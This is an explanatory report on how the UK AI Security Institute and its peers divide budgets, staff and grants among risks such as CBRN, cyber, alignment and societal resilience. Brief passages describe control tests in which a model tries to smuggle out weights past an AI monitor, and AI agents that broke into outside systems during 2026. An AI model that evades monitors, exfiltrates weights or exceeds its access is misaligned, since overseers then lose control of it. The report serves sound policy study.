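# How Government AI Institutes Divide Their Budgets, Staff and Grants Among Risks

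## The institutes, the risk categories and the crowding-out worry

An AI institute is a government body that tests advanced AI systems and researches their risks. Britain founded the first in November 2023. It became the model for bodies in the United States, Japan, Canada, France, South Korea and Singapore, according to the OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026), an entry in a database of national AI policies. The institutes have modest budgets and a long list of dangers to study, from AI's help with chemical weapons to the failure of public services that rely too heavily on AI. Some critics worry that a few catastrophic and measurable risks take up the resources, leaving too little for the others.

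### What an institute does

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) does four kinds of work. It tests leading companies' models before and after release by setting them tasks, such as breaking into a practice computer network, and scoring the results. It does its own research, including on remedies. It also funds outside researchers, and puts its grant money at more than £15 million. Finally, it advises the government. In late 2026 the Prime Minister asked it to publish its letter briefing him on the growing risks, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

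AISI has no power over companies. Its founding document, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), says that AISI "is not a regulator", will not declare any system safe, and is not responsible for decisions to release one. Companies give it access voluntarily. LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’* relayed a Financial Times report of September 2026 that Anthropic, one of the leading developers, had withheld its latest model from AISI. A Cabinet Office spokesperson replied that AISI still worked closely with Anthropic and had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release.

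The US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US CAISI), is part of NIST, the federal standards agency, and was recently renamed. Its web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists voluntary agreements with developers, voluntary standards and unclassified testing among its duties, but does not mention grants. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies is legally required to listen to the centre, and that it played only a marginal part in the decision to put export controls on two Anthropic models.

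There is less evidence for the other countries. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* presents the Australian AI Safety Institute as a partner for sharing findings, testing methods and possibly staff, as research bodies do. The OECD classes the British institute as an advisory body, so the institutes that copied it probably lack regulatory powers, but this is an inference that needs checking for each country. The European Union is the clear exception. Its nearest equivalent of an institute, the AI Office, is also a regulator, through which the European Commission enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models.

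The institutes are small as well. AISI, which says it is the largest government team in its field, has just over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. Transformer put US CAISI's 2026 funding at about $15 million, a little over a sixth of AISI's, and its staff at less than a third of AISI's. An Associated Press story on ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), put the funding at $10 million, or "about one-eighth" of AISI's. The figures differ because Transformer adds half of a $10 million loan spread over two years. AISI may not stay small for long, since the British government announced an additional £120 million for it in October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

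### Five categories of risk

Institutes use their own headings for what they study, and the headings change. Five broader categories make the records comparable.

CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and here it means the risk that AI helps someone make or use them. A test of whether a model can guide an untrained person through growing a dangerous virus would fall in this category. The closest heading at the AI Security Institute (AISI) is "dual-use science", and the institute deliberately leaves the details of that work out of *Our Research Agenda*.

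Cyber misuse means using AI to carry out or assist attacks on computer systems. AISI has built more than 80 automated tests of skills such as finding software vulnerabilities and writing attack tools. The hardest tests require roughly professional skill.

Alignment is research on making AI systems act as intended. The category also includes work on keeping a misbehaving system under human oversight, which researchers call control. One AISI benchmark has 50 tasks that test whether a system could copy itself across the internet without permission. In one task, the model tries to smuggle out a model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behavior) while doing a legitimate job monitored by a second AI system. AISI separates alignment, control and autonomy, so the merged category will look larger than any of its parts.

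Societal resilience is the capacity of institutions, workplaces, services and public debate to withstand harm from widely used AI. A study of how a hospital keeps operating when its AI system gives wrong answers would fall under this category.

In the UK grants, "systemic risk" means risk to the social systems in which people use AI. For example, if many banks rely on the same model and all sell at once because of its output, the market can fall even if each bank acted sensibly.

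The EU AI Act defines "systemic risk" differently. It means a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models that has a significant effect on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society that can spread at scale. The Act's recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before its articles) include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks and offensive cyber capabilities among the examples. Testing whether a leading model can help make a pathogen is therefore systemic-risk work under the EU definition but CBRN work under the British one. A study of hospitals that all depend on one modest scheduling program fits the British sense of systemic risk but not the EU one, because the program is not among the most capable general-purpose models. The OECD uses the term differently again, saying that AISI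 researches "systemic risks" and giving misuse and deceptive alignment (a system that only pretends to share its makers' aims) as examples. A total for "systemic risk" spending across countries is therefore close to meaningless unless the projects are first reclassified under a single definition.

### Three versions of the worry

Crowding out is the claim that money, staff or attention given to one kind of risk reduces what another receives. People who claim this can mean at least three things.

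In the absolute version of crowding out, societal resilience has less money this year than last because cyber misuse has more. In the relative version, its share of the total falls but its own funding does not. In the opportunity-cost version, new money that could have gone to societal resilience goes elsewhere.

An invented budget of 100 units shows how far apart these are.

| | Before | 50 units added, all for cyber misuse | 20 units cut, mostly from CBRN and cyber misuse |
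|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | 25 | 25 | 20 |
| Cyber misuse | 25 | 75 | 15 |
| Alignment | 20 | 20 | 18 |
| Societal resilience | 20 | 20 | 18 |
| Systemic risk (UK sense) | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| Total | 100 | 150 | 80 |
| Share of societal resilience | 20% | 13.3% | 22.5% |

When the government adds 50 units for cyber misuse, societal resilience keeps its 20 units but has a smaller share of the budget, so the crowding-out worry is false in its absolute version and true in its relative version. In the cut, societal resilience loses two units but its share rises, so the relative version is false. The absolute loss is real, but it is not crowding out, because CBRN and cyber misuse lose more.

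The table cannot show whether the opportunity-cost version is true, because that depends on what would have happened to the 50 units otherwise. If the institute was free to spend them as it liked, societal resilience did miss out. If ministers found the money only because cyber tests had frightened them, there would have been no 50 units without the cyber work, and the other fields lost nothing. The same uncertainty applies to the £120 million of October 2026, which the British government announced in a statement about resilience to "cyber, biological and emerging AI-enabled threats". That wording is some reason to doubt that the whole sum was ever available for, say, research on workplaces, but it is weak evidence, since governments often cite the most alarming reason for spending they wanted for other reasons.

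### The streetlight effect

The usual explanation for crowding out is the streetlight effect, the tendency to study what is easy to measure instead of what matters most. The name comes from an old joke about a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because the light is better there.

Applied to the institutes, the argument is roughly that funding will favour risks that are easier to measure. A cyber test has a task, a pass mark and a level of difficulty, so it produces a score that officials can compare from one year's model to the next and show to a minister. Harm to public trust is harder to measure. In 2023 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology expected studies of societal impact to draw partly on usage data and incident reports gathered after release, and it wrote of the "diffuse and hard-to-measure effects" of integrating AI into society. If funders reward results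 that they can see, the more measurable field will receive more money in the next round, use it to produce more results, and so attract further funding.

With a fixed budget, this produces the absolute version, as managers move staff from a study with no findings yet to a test suite with many. With a growing budget, it produces the relative version, as the new money goes to fields with measurable results and funding for the others stays flat. Crowding out can also happen before anyone draws up a budget, because a researcher who cannot promise a measurable outcome may never write the proposal, and the accounts will not show the lost opportunity.

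NIST comes closest to instructing an institute to focus on the risks that are easiest to measure. It says the US centre "will focus on demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" in its evaluations of risks to national security. Demonstrable and measurable are similar criteria, though not identical.

Governments may instead favour CBRN and cyber misuse because they think these the gravest dangers, or because nobody else can do the work. Only governments can run tests that need very sensitive knowledge, as the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology argued when it founded AISI. The criteria in AISI's research agenda are severe and widespread harm or a threat to national security, a strong link to the most advanced AI, and suitability for a government-backed body. They do not include ease of measurement. Some exclusions are also government policy.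 When ministers renamed the institute in February 2025, the Department's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". We would therefore expect a tilt towards CBRN and cyber misuse even without a streetlight effect. Distinguishing the two explanations requires comparing the funding for risks that are grave but hard to measure with the funding for those that are minor but easy to measure.

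### Kinds of evidence

No single public record shows how an institute divides its resources. Seven kinds of evidence each catch a part:

- Budget lines give the total and its growth, and occasionally a sum that a government has reserved for one risk.
- Staff lists, job advertisements and contracts show which teams exist and what an institute buys from outside, which is often the nearest thing to a breakdown of its internal spending.
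- Grant awards name the project and sometimes the sum, so they allow the most direct count by risk.
- Published research shows what an institute finished and was willing to release.
- Comparison between countries can show whether a tilt towards certain risks is peculiar to one government or common to all.
- A before-and-after comparison, around a change of remit or a new sum of money, can show whether one field shrank when another grew.
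- Experiments could test the mechanism itself, for example by giving reviewers proposals that differ only in how measurable the outcome is.

Publication counts need the most careful interpretation, because secrecy affects research on some risks more than others. AISI withholds the details of its dual-use science, so a low count of CBRN papers is poor evidence of low spending on CBRN. The problem is worse in the United States, where the centre has stopped publishing its research altogether, according to a November 2026 Associated Press report. Congress had begun to ask why in August. A count of American publications after the centre stopped would mainly reflect the administration's disclosure policy.

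### Coding rules

A coding rule is a stated rule for assigning a grant, post or paper to a risk category. The main rule is to classify a project by the harm it studies, whatever the name of the programme that funded it. A grant from a fund with "systemic" in its title can therefore count as cyber misuse.

Many projects fit two categories. For example, AISI has planned tests with its cyber team of whether an AI system could attack a developer's own infrastructure and steal model weights. Such an attack would ordinarily be called a cyber attack, but the tests count as alignment because their stated purpose is to find out when a system could escape its controls. A project that fits two categories generally counts once, with its whole sum, under the harm that its stated aim puts first. If the second category is just as reasonable and the choice would change a comparison, the comparison should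 show both counts.

Societal resilience and systemic risk (in the UK sense) are the hardest pair to separate. A project counts as societal resilience if the harm falls on a single institution, service or workplace, or on public debate. It counts as systemic risk if it focuses on failure spreading from one institution to others, or on many institutions failing together. AISI's work on human influence (manipulation and persuasion by AI) counts as societal resilience because the threat is to public debate. None of the six risk domains in AISI's research agenda has "systemic" in its name, so a count based on those headings would show no in-house work on systemic risk, even if AISI's researchers were doing some.

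Some work fits none of the five categories. Research on how to run evaluations well serves all of them, and much of AISI's work on criminal misuse concerns fraud or child sexual abuse material, which counts as cyber misuse only when the crime is an attack on a computer system. Such projects stay in the total under "general or other" because leaving them out would inflate every other category's share, and the largest categories would gain the most percentage points.

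## Budget lines: what the UK government has set aside

The British government publishes AISI's budget as one figure a year, with no division by risk, so readers can't see how much goes on CBRN and how much on societal resilience. The figures do show whether the total budget was growing, which matters for crowding out. Before ministers found new money in October 2026, the plan was for a slightly smaller budget, held flat in cash terms until 2030.

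### From £66 million to £60 million

AISI grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the government set up in 2023. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) called the taskforce the first state body dedicated to the safety of advanced AI, and claimed that it was "investing more than any other nation". The early spending of the taskforce and the institute is hard to trace. In the memorandum to DSIT's *Supplementary Estimate 2025-26*, officials recorded no research spending by AISI in 2024/25, saying that "AISI was established at the start of 2025-26". This cannot be literally true, because AISI was founded in November 2023. Most likely, AISI got its own budget line when the financial year began in April 2025, and its earlier costs were included in another line, perhaps the £624 million spent on "other DSIT programmes" in 2024/25.

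A usable series of budget figures therefore starts in 2025/26. DSIT allocated AISI £66 million for that year, a little under 0.5% of the department's £13.9 billion research and development budget. DSIT called the sum "continued investment", which also suggests earlier funding under a different heading.

In the June 2025 Spending Review, the Treasury set departments' budgets for several years ahead. AISI got £240 million, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*, out of £2 billion for the AI Opportunities Action Plan, which also funded more computing capacity and a Sovereign AI Unit to back British companies. Four months later, DSIT (2025) split AISI's money into £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30 in its research and development plans. The department's press release of the same day, *£55 billion R&D funding boost to unlock UK breakthroughs*, also included the £240 million.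 This was the money already announced in June, so adding the two announcements together would count it twice.

AISI's allocation falls from £66 million in 2025/26 to £60 million in 2029/30, a cut of 9% in cash terms. If prices rise by an illustrative 2% a year, £60 million in 2029/30 will buy what about £55 million bought in 2025/26, making the cut 16% after inflation. DSIT says in a footnote to AISI's line that the funding reflects planned activity "to maintain current operations". It does not explain how a smaller sum would do that, which seems difficult unless 2025/26 included one-off costs.

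DSIT's whole research budget was due to grow in real terms over the period, so a general squeeze does not explain AISI's lack of growth. Of the nine bodies and programmes in the department's table, only AISI and the UK's contribution to EU programmes have less money in 2029/30 than in 2025/26, and the EU contribution falls largely because a temporary guarantee scheme is ending. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds high-risk science, goes from £184 million to £400 million. As late as autumn 2025, then, the government had decided to hold AISI's budget roughly steady while most of the others grew. With a steady budget, AISI can give one team more money only by taking it from another or finding savings.

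### Allocation, final budget and outturn

All of these figures are allocations, meaning plans. The outturn is what an organisation did spend, and there are two stages in between. Early in the financial year a department asks Parliament for its money in a Main Estimate. Towards the end of the year it asks for changes in a Supplementary Estimate, which fixes the final budget. AISI's figures so far look like this:

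| Date | Document | Period | Sum for AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | R&D allocations | 2025/26 | £66m |
| June 2025 | Spending Review | 2026/27 to 2029/30 | £240m in total |
| October 2025 | R&D plans | 2026/27 to 2029/30 | £60m a year |
| February 2026 | Supplementary Estimate | 2025/26 | £69.0m |
| May 2026 | Main Estimate | 2026/27 | £60m |
| October 2026 | Budget | No years given | £120m extra |

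The February figure includes a £3 million increase that DSIT made to AISI's 2025/26 budget during the year. DSIT explained only changes of more than 10%, so the reason for the increase is unknown. Measured from this final budget, AISI's funding fell by £9 million, or 13%. DSIT made the same comparison in its Main Estimate memorandum for 2026/27 and attributed the fall to the Spending Review settlement. The 9% figure is also correct, but it compares the original plans for each year. The 13% is probably closer to what AISI's managers noticed. In June 2026, AISI's website still gave its funding as £66 million a year, which was out of date by then.

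Allocations can change substantially after they are published. In the October 2025 plans, DSIT warned that its figures "should be treated as a guide", because it meant to move money between years, take it from programmes that underspend and reduce investments that perform poorly. The Office for Life Sciences, another line in the same table, had a planned budget of £129 million for 2025/26, nearly six times the £22.3 million it had by the Supplementary Estimate. DSIT had transferred £43.1 million of the difference to the health department and the devolved governments, and much of the rest to UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder of research. AISI's budget also changed, but it rose, and by a tiny amount in comparison.

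There is still no public outturn to compare with the £69.0 million. The performance overview in the 2025/26 annual report, which DSIT (2026) laid before Parliament in July, credits AISI with testing more than 30 of the most advanced models but does not give the cost. The figure will probably appear in the next Supplementary Estimate, in early 2027, since the last one, from February 2026, compared each research budget with the previous year's outturn.

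This comparison may not remain possible, because Andy Burnham's new government disbanded DSIT in July 2026. Ruth Anderson, a parliamentary secretary, told the House of Lords that AISI would become part of the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, according to Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans*. UKRI and the Sovereign AI Unit went to a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. Anderson confirmed that UKRI would keep its £9.22 billion. Computer Weekly reported no matching promise about AISI's £60 million, although one peer, Lionel Tarassenko, had asked for reassurance that AISI would not lose momentum. There is no sign that AISI lost the money in the move, but its budget used to appear in a table alongside those of comparable research bodies, and its new office may report spending in a different format.

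The budget line also omits non-cash support. AISI has priority access to publicly funded computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion, which is many times its annual budget. Nobody has published how much of that capacity AISI uses, or for which risks. The accounts could therefore understate the cost of a research programme that needs a lot of computing but few people.

### The £360 million figure

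A much larger figure has circulated in the press. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) described AISI as "backed by £360mil of government money". That figure equals the £240 million from the Spending Review plus the additional £120 million from the October Budget, but this sum cannot be its source because the article appeared on 26 May 2026, five months before the Treasury announced the extra money.

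The allocations that existed in May come to £306 million over five years (£66 million in the first year and £60 million in each of the next four), or £309 million with the Supplementary Estimate. That leaves a little over £50 million of the £360 million unexplained. The difference could be spending by the taskforce and the institute before April 2025, or the £360 million could be six years at £60 million, but both explanations are guesses. The £360 million is a multi-year total, not an annual budget, and it does not include the October money. The documented total is £306 million for the five years to March 2030, which rises to £426 million if AISI receives the whole additional £120 million within that time.

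### The October 2026 Budget

John Healey, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, presented his Budget on 28 October 2026. HM Treasury had announced the AI measures four days earlier in *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). Five of them appear to relate to AI's risks.

| Measure | Sum | Period | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | £165m | None given | £100m for a laboratory that uses AI to detect and track biological threats; £65m for surveillance and medical countermeasures |
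| AISI | £120m | None given | Testing, research and technical standards |
| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability (NERV) Centre | £70m | None given | AI tools that look for weaknesses in infrastructure and the wider economy |
| National Cyber Shield | £60m | None given | AI agents for cyber defence, including a £25m challenge fund for companies |
| AI Economics Institute | £23m | Three years | Research on productivity, growth, jobs and living standards |

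The rest of the package went mainly to industry and adoption, through investment in British AI companies, procurement contracts, chip design, a prize for useful applications, and partnerships with regional mayors. CNA's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* put the whole package at around £600 million, and the lines published on 24 October add up to £621 million. "AI security" is a generous label for all of it, since a chip design academy is not AI security in any ordinary sense. After the Budget, *Budget Bytes* (2026), from the technology trade body techUK, put the total at more than £700 million, having added a £60 million AI Pathfinder Fund and another £20 million for procurement. techUK classed £415 million of this as AI security, which is the sum of the first four lines in the table.

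The cyber lines were at most partly a reaction to the events of that week. On 22 October, governments and companies had taken websites offline after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a programming language on which much of the web runs. But ITPro's *Autumn Budget 2026* (2026) notes that the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's technical authority on cyber security, had first announced the Cyber Shield in May.

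The Treasury gave a three-year period for the AI Economics Institute's funding but none for AISI's £120 million, so the size of AISI's future annual budget is unclear. If the money is spread evenly over the four years of the current plan, including the one already half gone, the annual budget rises from £60 million to £90 million. It rises to £100 million if the money is spread over the three years from April 2027, and to £120 million if it is spread over two years. Even the lowest of these figures is well above the £69.0 million that AISI had in 2025/26, so any of the schedules would more than reverse the cut. A two-year increase would suit one-off purchases and short contracts, while an extra £30 million a year to 2030 would pay for permanent staff, so the schedule might well affect which kinds of research AISI favours.

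The government had announced the Economics Institute in March 2026 to work with a "future of work unit" on AI's effects on productivity and labour markets, according to a statement reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 17th March 2026* (2026). The institute's additional £23 million over three years is about £7.7 million a year, but in the same release the Treasury also promised £10 million a year for understanding how AI will reshape jobs and industry. If both figures refer to the same body, the three-year total is £30 million, and about £7 million of it must come from money that the government had already set aside.

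### The National Agentic Security Unit

One sum is missing from both the Treasury's release and techUK's list. Professional Security (2026), a trade magazine that went through the Budget text, reports that the government will spend £154 million on strengthening cyber defences and £40 million on a National Agentic Security Unit "to investigate and respond to rogue agentic incidents". An agent here is an AI system that carries out long tasks on a computer by itself. In several such incidents during 2026, agents under test or in training broke into outside organisations' systems, including an Australian government website.

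Is the £40 million separate money? It seems to be separate from the cyber funding. The Cyber Shield and the NERV Centre cost £130 million together, and a further £40 million would make £170 million, which does not fit into £154 million. (This assumes that the £154 million contains both programmes in full. The £24 million left over may include the new cyber training centre in Manchester, for which the Treasury gave no price.)

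For now, the £40 million for the incident response unit seems to be additional to AISI's £120 million, though there is some doubt about who will spend it. Professional Security listed the two sums separately, and the Treasury's announcement of the £120 million mentioned testing, research and standards but not incident response. Both facts suggest separate money. However, AISI is an obvious partner for the unit. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reported that on 12 October Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, announced that AISI, the National Cyber Security Centre and the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport would together work out how to respond to and contain incidents with AI agents. If the unit is funded from AISI's increase, the institute's other work gains £80 million, not £120 million.

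The unit matters more to the division among risks than its size suggests, because its funding is the only new sum that the government has publicly tied to AI systems acting outside their instructions. Keeping such systems under human oversight counts as alignment, but that category is for research, and investigating a break-in after the event is closer to police work. Counting the whole £40 million as alignment would overstate what alignment researchers received.

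### What the shares mean

Across the four security lines, biosecurity gets about 40% of the £415 million, cyber 31% and AISI 29%. The table shows these shares and how they change depending on what is included. Someone worried about crowding out could conclude from these three figures alone that two catastrophic, measurable risks had taken 71% of the new money.

| Lines included | Total | Biosecurity | Cyber | AISI | Agentic unit | Economics Institute |
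|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four security lines | £415m | 40% | 31% | 29% | – | – |
| With the Economics Institute | £438m | 38% | 30% | 27% | – | 5% |
| With the Economics Institute and the agentic unit | £478m | 35% | 27% | 25% | 8% | 5% |
| Four security lines and company credits | £615m | 59% | 21% | 20% | – | – |

Adding the AI Economics Institute, which takes 5% of the larger total, lowers no other share by more than about two percentage points. The figures are correct, but they show almost nothing about how research is divided among AI's risks, even though they put spending on biosecurity at seven times spending on studying how AI affects jobs.

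The main problem is that the biosecurity money does not seem to fit the CBRN category, which covers research on how AI helps someone make or use a weapon. By the Treasury's description, the AI Biosecurity Lab will instead use AI to detect and track biological threats. The other £65 million will go to surveillance and medical countermeasures for priority pathogens, which governments would want even without language models. A natural pandemic is one of the threats officials had in mind.

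Some of the £165 million may still belong under CBRN in the strict sense. A warning system or a vaccine works just as well against a virus designed with AI's help, so a government that feared such an attack might sensibly spend more on defence than on measuring the threat. The remit could also be wider than the first announcement suggested. Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* said that details had yet to emerge and that the lab was expected to identify risks that powerful AI systems might create. Until the government publishes a remit, it is defensible to count anything from none of the money to a substantial part, and the 40% is an upper limit that the true figure is unlikely to come near.

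The same is largely true of cyber. The Shield and the NERV Centre will use AI to defend computer systems against attackers, whether or not those attackers use AI. The link to cyber misuse is closer than in biology, because AI has made finding software flaws so much faster that defenders need the same tools. But the job of finding out what attackers can do with AI systems belongs to AISI, not to either of these bodies.

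The government has not split AISI's own £120 million, which is 29% of the £415 million, by risk. The Treasury described the money by activity (testing, research, standards), and each activity could serve any of the five categories. James Mackay, the head of a company that trains staff in security, told Professional Security that the money would help to shape what safe adoption of AI looks like. That would put part of it under societal resilience, but there is nothing in the Treasury's text to confirm or exclude this. Alignment and societal resilience could therefore each receive anywhere between zero and 29% of the £415 million, a range too wide to test whether one crowds out the other. Narrowing it would take evidence from inside the institute about its teams and contracts.

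Then there are the company credits. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised the biosecurity initiative up to £200 million in model credits, which are prepaid use of their AI systems. Some news reports turned these into cash. In LBC's *Tech tycoons must not be allowed to 'let rip' with AI* the lab is "backed by up to £200 million" from the two companies and £100 million from the government, as if the sums were of the same kind. A summary at the top of TechRadar's *The UK government wants to invest £100 million* has £200 million going into the lab as investment, although the article below it explains that these are credits. (The same summary gives £160 million for the two cyber programmes, which should be £130 million.)

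Credits are not public money, so they do not belong in a count of what the government set aside. They are also worth less than the same amount of cash, because the lab cannot use them to hire staff such as virologists. It can spend them only with the companies that gave them, presumably at prices those companies set. The words "up to" also mean that the full amount may not arrive. Counting the credits at face value would raise biosecurity's share from 40% to 59% and lower AISI's to 20%, even though the allocation of public money would be unchanged.

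The shares in the table also cover only new money, so they don't show how well funded each programme already was. AISI already had £240 million for the four years to March 2030. Cyber defence had other funding too, including a £210 million Government Cyber Action Plan that DSIT published in January 2026. The sums are also hard to compare because the Economics Institute's £23 million covers three years, while the periods for the others are unknown.

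Annual figures are more informative for comparing security research with research on AI's effects on society. AISI has £60 million a year before any of the new money, while the government plans £10 million a year for understanding AI's effects on jobs and industry. That six-to-one ratio will probably widen to between nine and twelve to one once the £120 million begins to arrive. Part of the gap exists because ministers gave the study of jobs and productivity to a separate institute, so a low count of such work at AISI would not by itself mean that cyber tests had displaced it.

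## Staff, teams and contracts inside the UK institute

AISI does not publish how many staff work on each risk. It does publish a total for its technical staff, a research agenda and job advertisements that name its teams, and ministers have described its work to Parliament. These sources show which risks have a team and roughly where AISI has been hiring, but not how large any team is.

### How many people work there

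In 2023 the government employed 14 researchers in the Frontier AI Taskforce, according to a written answer on Parallel Parliament. The AI Security Institute claimed over 100 technical staff on its home page in both June and October 2026. Another of its pages still had "over 30" beside news from February 2026, presumably because nobody had updated the text. The true number of technical staff may be well above 100, and that figure excludes the policy, operations and strategy teams, which the institute lists without numbers in its *About*.

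Ministers have given better figures for other teams. Ian Murray (2025), in *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and Responsible Technology Adoption Unit*, told Parliament that the adoption unit, then part of DSIT, had about 32.9 full-time equivalent staff in March 2024. One web search found no similar answer about AISI and no freedom-of-information reply giving its headcount by team, but it could easily have missed one. A freedom-of-information request for that headcount might succeed at least in part. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology released some of the information sought in its *Response* (2024) to questions about how AISI chose the guests for a conference and what it would spend.

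In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, a letter to AISI's director, Liam Byrne (2026) complained that his committee had asked in July to meet the institute and in September was offered a date when MPs would be away. The committee wanted evidence for an inquiry into AI, business and the future of the workforce. AISI was changing departments that summer, so this may have been just a scheduling mix-up.

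Even a full staff list would account for only part of the money. AISI advertises technical salaries of £65,000 to £145,000, and its *Expression of Interest- Chem Bio* lists a pension contribution of 28.97% of base pay on top. At those rates, 100 technical staff would cost £7.7 million if all earned the lowest salary and £16.7 million if all earned the highest, before National Insurance, or between 13% and 28% of a £60 million budget. The rest has to cover other people's pay, computing and outside contracts, and may be divided differently among risks. A team of five that runs laboratory trials could well cost more than a team of ten that writes mathematical proofs.

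### The research agenda

The fullest public description of AISI's work is its 2025 research agenda, which the institute still called its most recent in June 2026. Its eleven headings cover six risk domains, two kinds of research on testing methods, and three kinds of "solutions". The table's last column matches the headings by subject to teams that advertised for staff in 2026.

| Heading in the agenda | Category | Team hiring in 2026 |
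|---|---|---|
| Cyber Misuse | Cyber misuse | Cyber and Autonomous Systems |
| Dual-use Science | CBRN | Chem Bio |
| Criminal Misuse | Mostly general or other | – |
| Autonomous Systems | Alignment | Cyber and Autonomous Systems |
| Societal Resilience | Societal resilience; systemic risk (UK sense) | One research post, team not named |
| Human Influence | Societal resilience | Human Influence |
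| Science of Evaluations | General or other | – |
| Capabilities Post-Training | General or other | – |
| Safeguard Analysis | General or other | Red Team (probably) |
| Control | Alignment | Control Red Team |
| Alignment | Alignment | Alignment Red Team; Model Transparency; Agentic AI Risk Modelling and Mitigations |

AISI's main criteria for choosing these risks are severity, a strong link to the most advanced AI and fit with a government-backed body. It words the severity criterion in two ways. In one passage it looks for risks that could cause severe and widespread harm *or* threaten national security. A few paragraphs later, it describes its domains as those that could cause such harm *and* threaten national security. Mass overreliance on AI at work easily meets the first version, but to meet the second, somebody would have to argue that it also threatens national security. The difference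 may be careless drafting, but a manager who had to cut a team could use the stricter version to argue against societal research.

AISI prefers work that suits a government body, which favours chemical and biological research because it needs secret knowledge. The criteria do not exclude work that universities can do, since AISI has a team studying how people become attached to chatbots. AISI has not published weights for the criteria and says that it considers other factors too, so nobody could derive a staffing plan from them.

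The number of headings also doesn't show how funding is divided. Alignment has three of the eleven headings and CBRN has one, but that doesn't mean alignment gets three times as much money.

AISI has its own plans for systemic risk in the UK sense, which it lists under Societal Resilience. It intended to model market instability caused by AI agents interacting with each other, and danger to critical infrastructure from AI built into core systems. Other topics under the heading, such as human overreliance, are closer to societal resilience proper. AISI called all of this a new activity for 2025 and wrote about its methods mostly in the future tense. Of the five risk domains it describes in detail, this is the only one for which it gave no example of work already under way. That could be because the team was neglected or only because it was new, so it doesn't show how well the work was funded.

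Shorter official lists are a less reliable guide to AISI's priorities than the agenda, because they leave out different domains. In October 2025 Baroness Lloyd (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, told the House of Lords that the institute's research included cyber and chemical-biological risks, criminal misuse and autonomous systems, but she did not mention societal resilience or human influence. Her list repeats the agenda's introduction almost word for word, and the agenda lists all six domains further down. The examples on the institute's *About* page include societal resilience and human influence but omit chemical-biological and criminal work.

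The most recent sign of what worries AISI is its November 2026 letter to the Prime Minister. According to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, AISI wrote that AI systems improving themselves without human involvement had come much closer, and that there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. That is an alignment concern, and it is hard to measure. Alignment teams will probably benefit from the £120 million increase, but the letter does not determine how the money is divided.

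### The renaming of February 2025

Peter Kyle, then the science secretary, announced the AI Safety Institute's new name, the AI Security Institute, at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. Ten days later, in a written statement to Parliament titled *AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) presented the new name as a better label for existing work, writing that it reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on". He gave chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as examples of the institute's concerns, and said its work did not centre on freedom of speech or on deciding what counts as bias and discrimination.

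In a letter sent the same day to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) used the future tense, saying that the institute *will not* focus on either subject and that other programmes in his department would handle them. The difference matters for crowding out. If the institute had done much work on these subjects, the renaming moved staff from one kind of harm to another, but if it hadn't, excluding them freed few people for other work. There are no figures for how many people worked on bias before or after February 2025, so the question stays open. "Always" is probably too strong, though, since DSIT included societal impacts in its plans when it founded the institute in 2023.

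The exclusion was narrower than the new name suggests. Research on manipulation by AI continued, and the societal resilience work began the same year. Kyle also warned in both documents that danger might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them, which allowed for work on alignment. He told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, open or closed.

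Kyle created only one team, which worked with the Home Office on criminal misuse. In one method AISI has described, researchers wrote requests for help with crime, some openly harmful and some ambiguous, such as how to embezzle from a company without the auditors noticing. They reworded these to make more requests, put them to a range of models, and had another model grade each reply as substantial help, insubstantial help or a refusal. AISI admits that the tests covered only text and single exchanges, and measured only whether a model complied. They did not measure whether the answers would help a criminal more than a search engine would, though AISI planned studies of that.

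Little research on social harm is easier to measure than this, so the team fits the streetlight explanation fairly well. It fits less well with the worry that catastrophic risks take all the resources, because fraud is not catastrophic in the way a pandemic is. Kyle gave no budget or headcount for the team. The team does not appear in the 2026 job advertisements, which could mean that it was full, had merged with another team or had closed.

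Kyle also named the institute's partners in defence and intelligence:

- the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, which belongs to the Ministry of Defence and helps AISI to assess what models can do in dual-use science;
- the Laboratory for AI Security Research;
- the National Cyber Security Centre;
- the "national security community", which he did not break down further.

The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the AI industry, objected to the first of these. In its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition*, the group took the partnership as a sign that the government was turning towards using advanced AI in defence and national security. Kyle's letter does not support that reading very well. He wrote that the laboratory's scientists were already working with AISI, and he described the work as testing models for dangerous abilities, which is different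 from putting them to military use.

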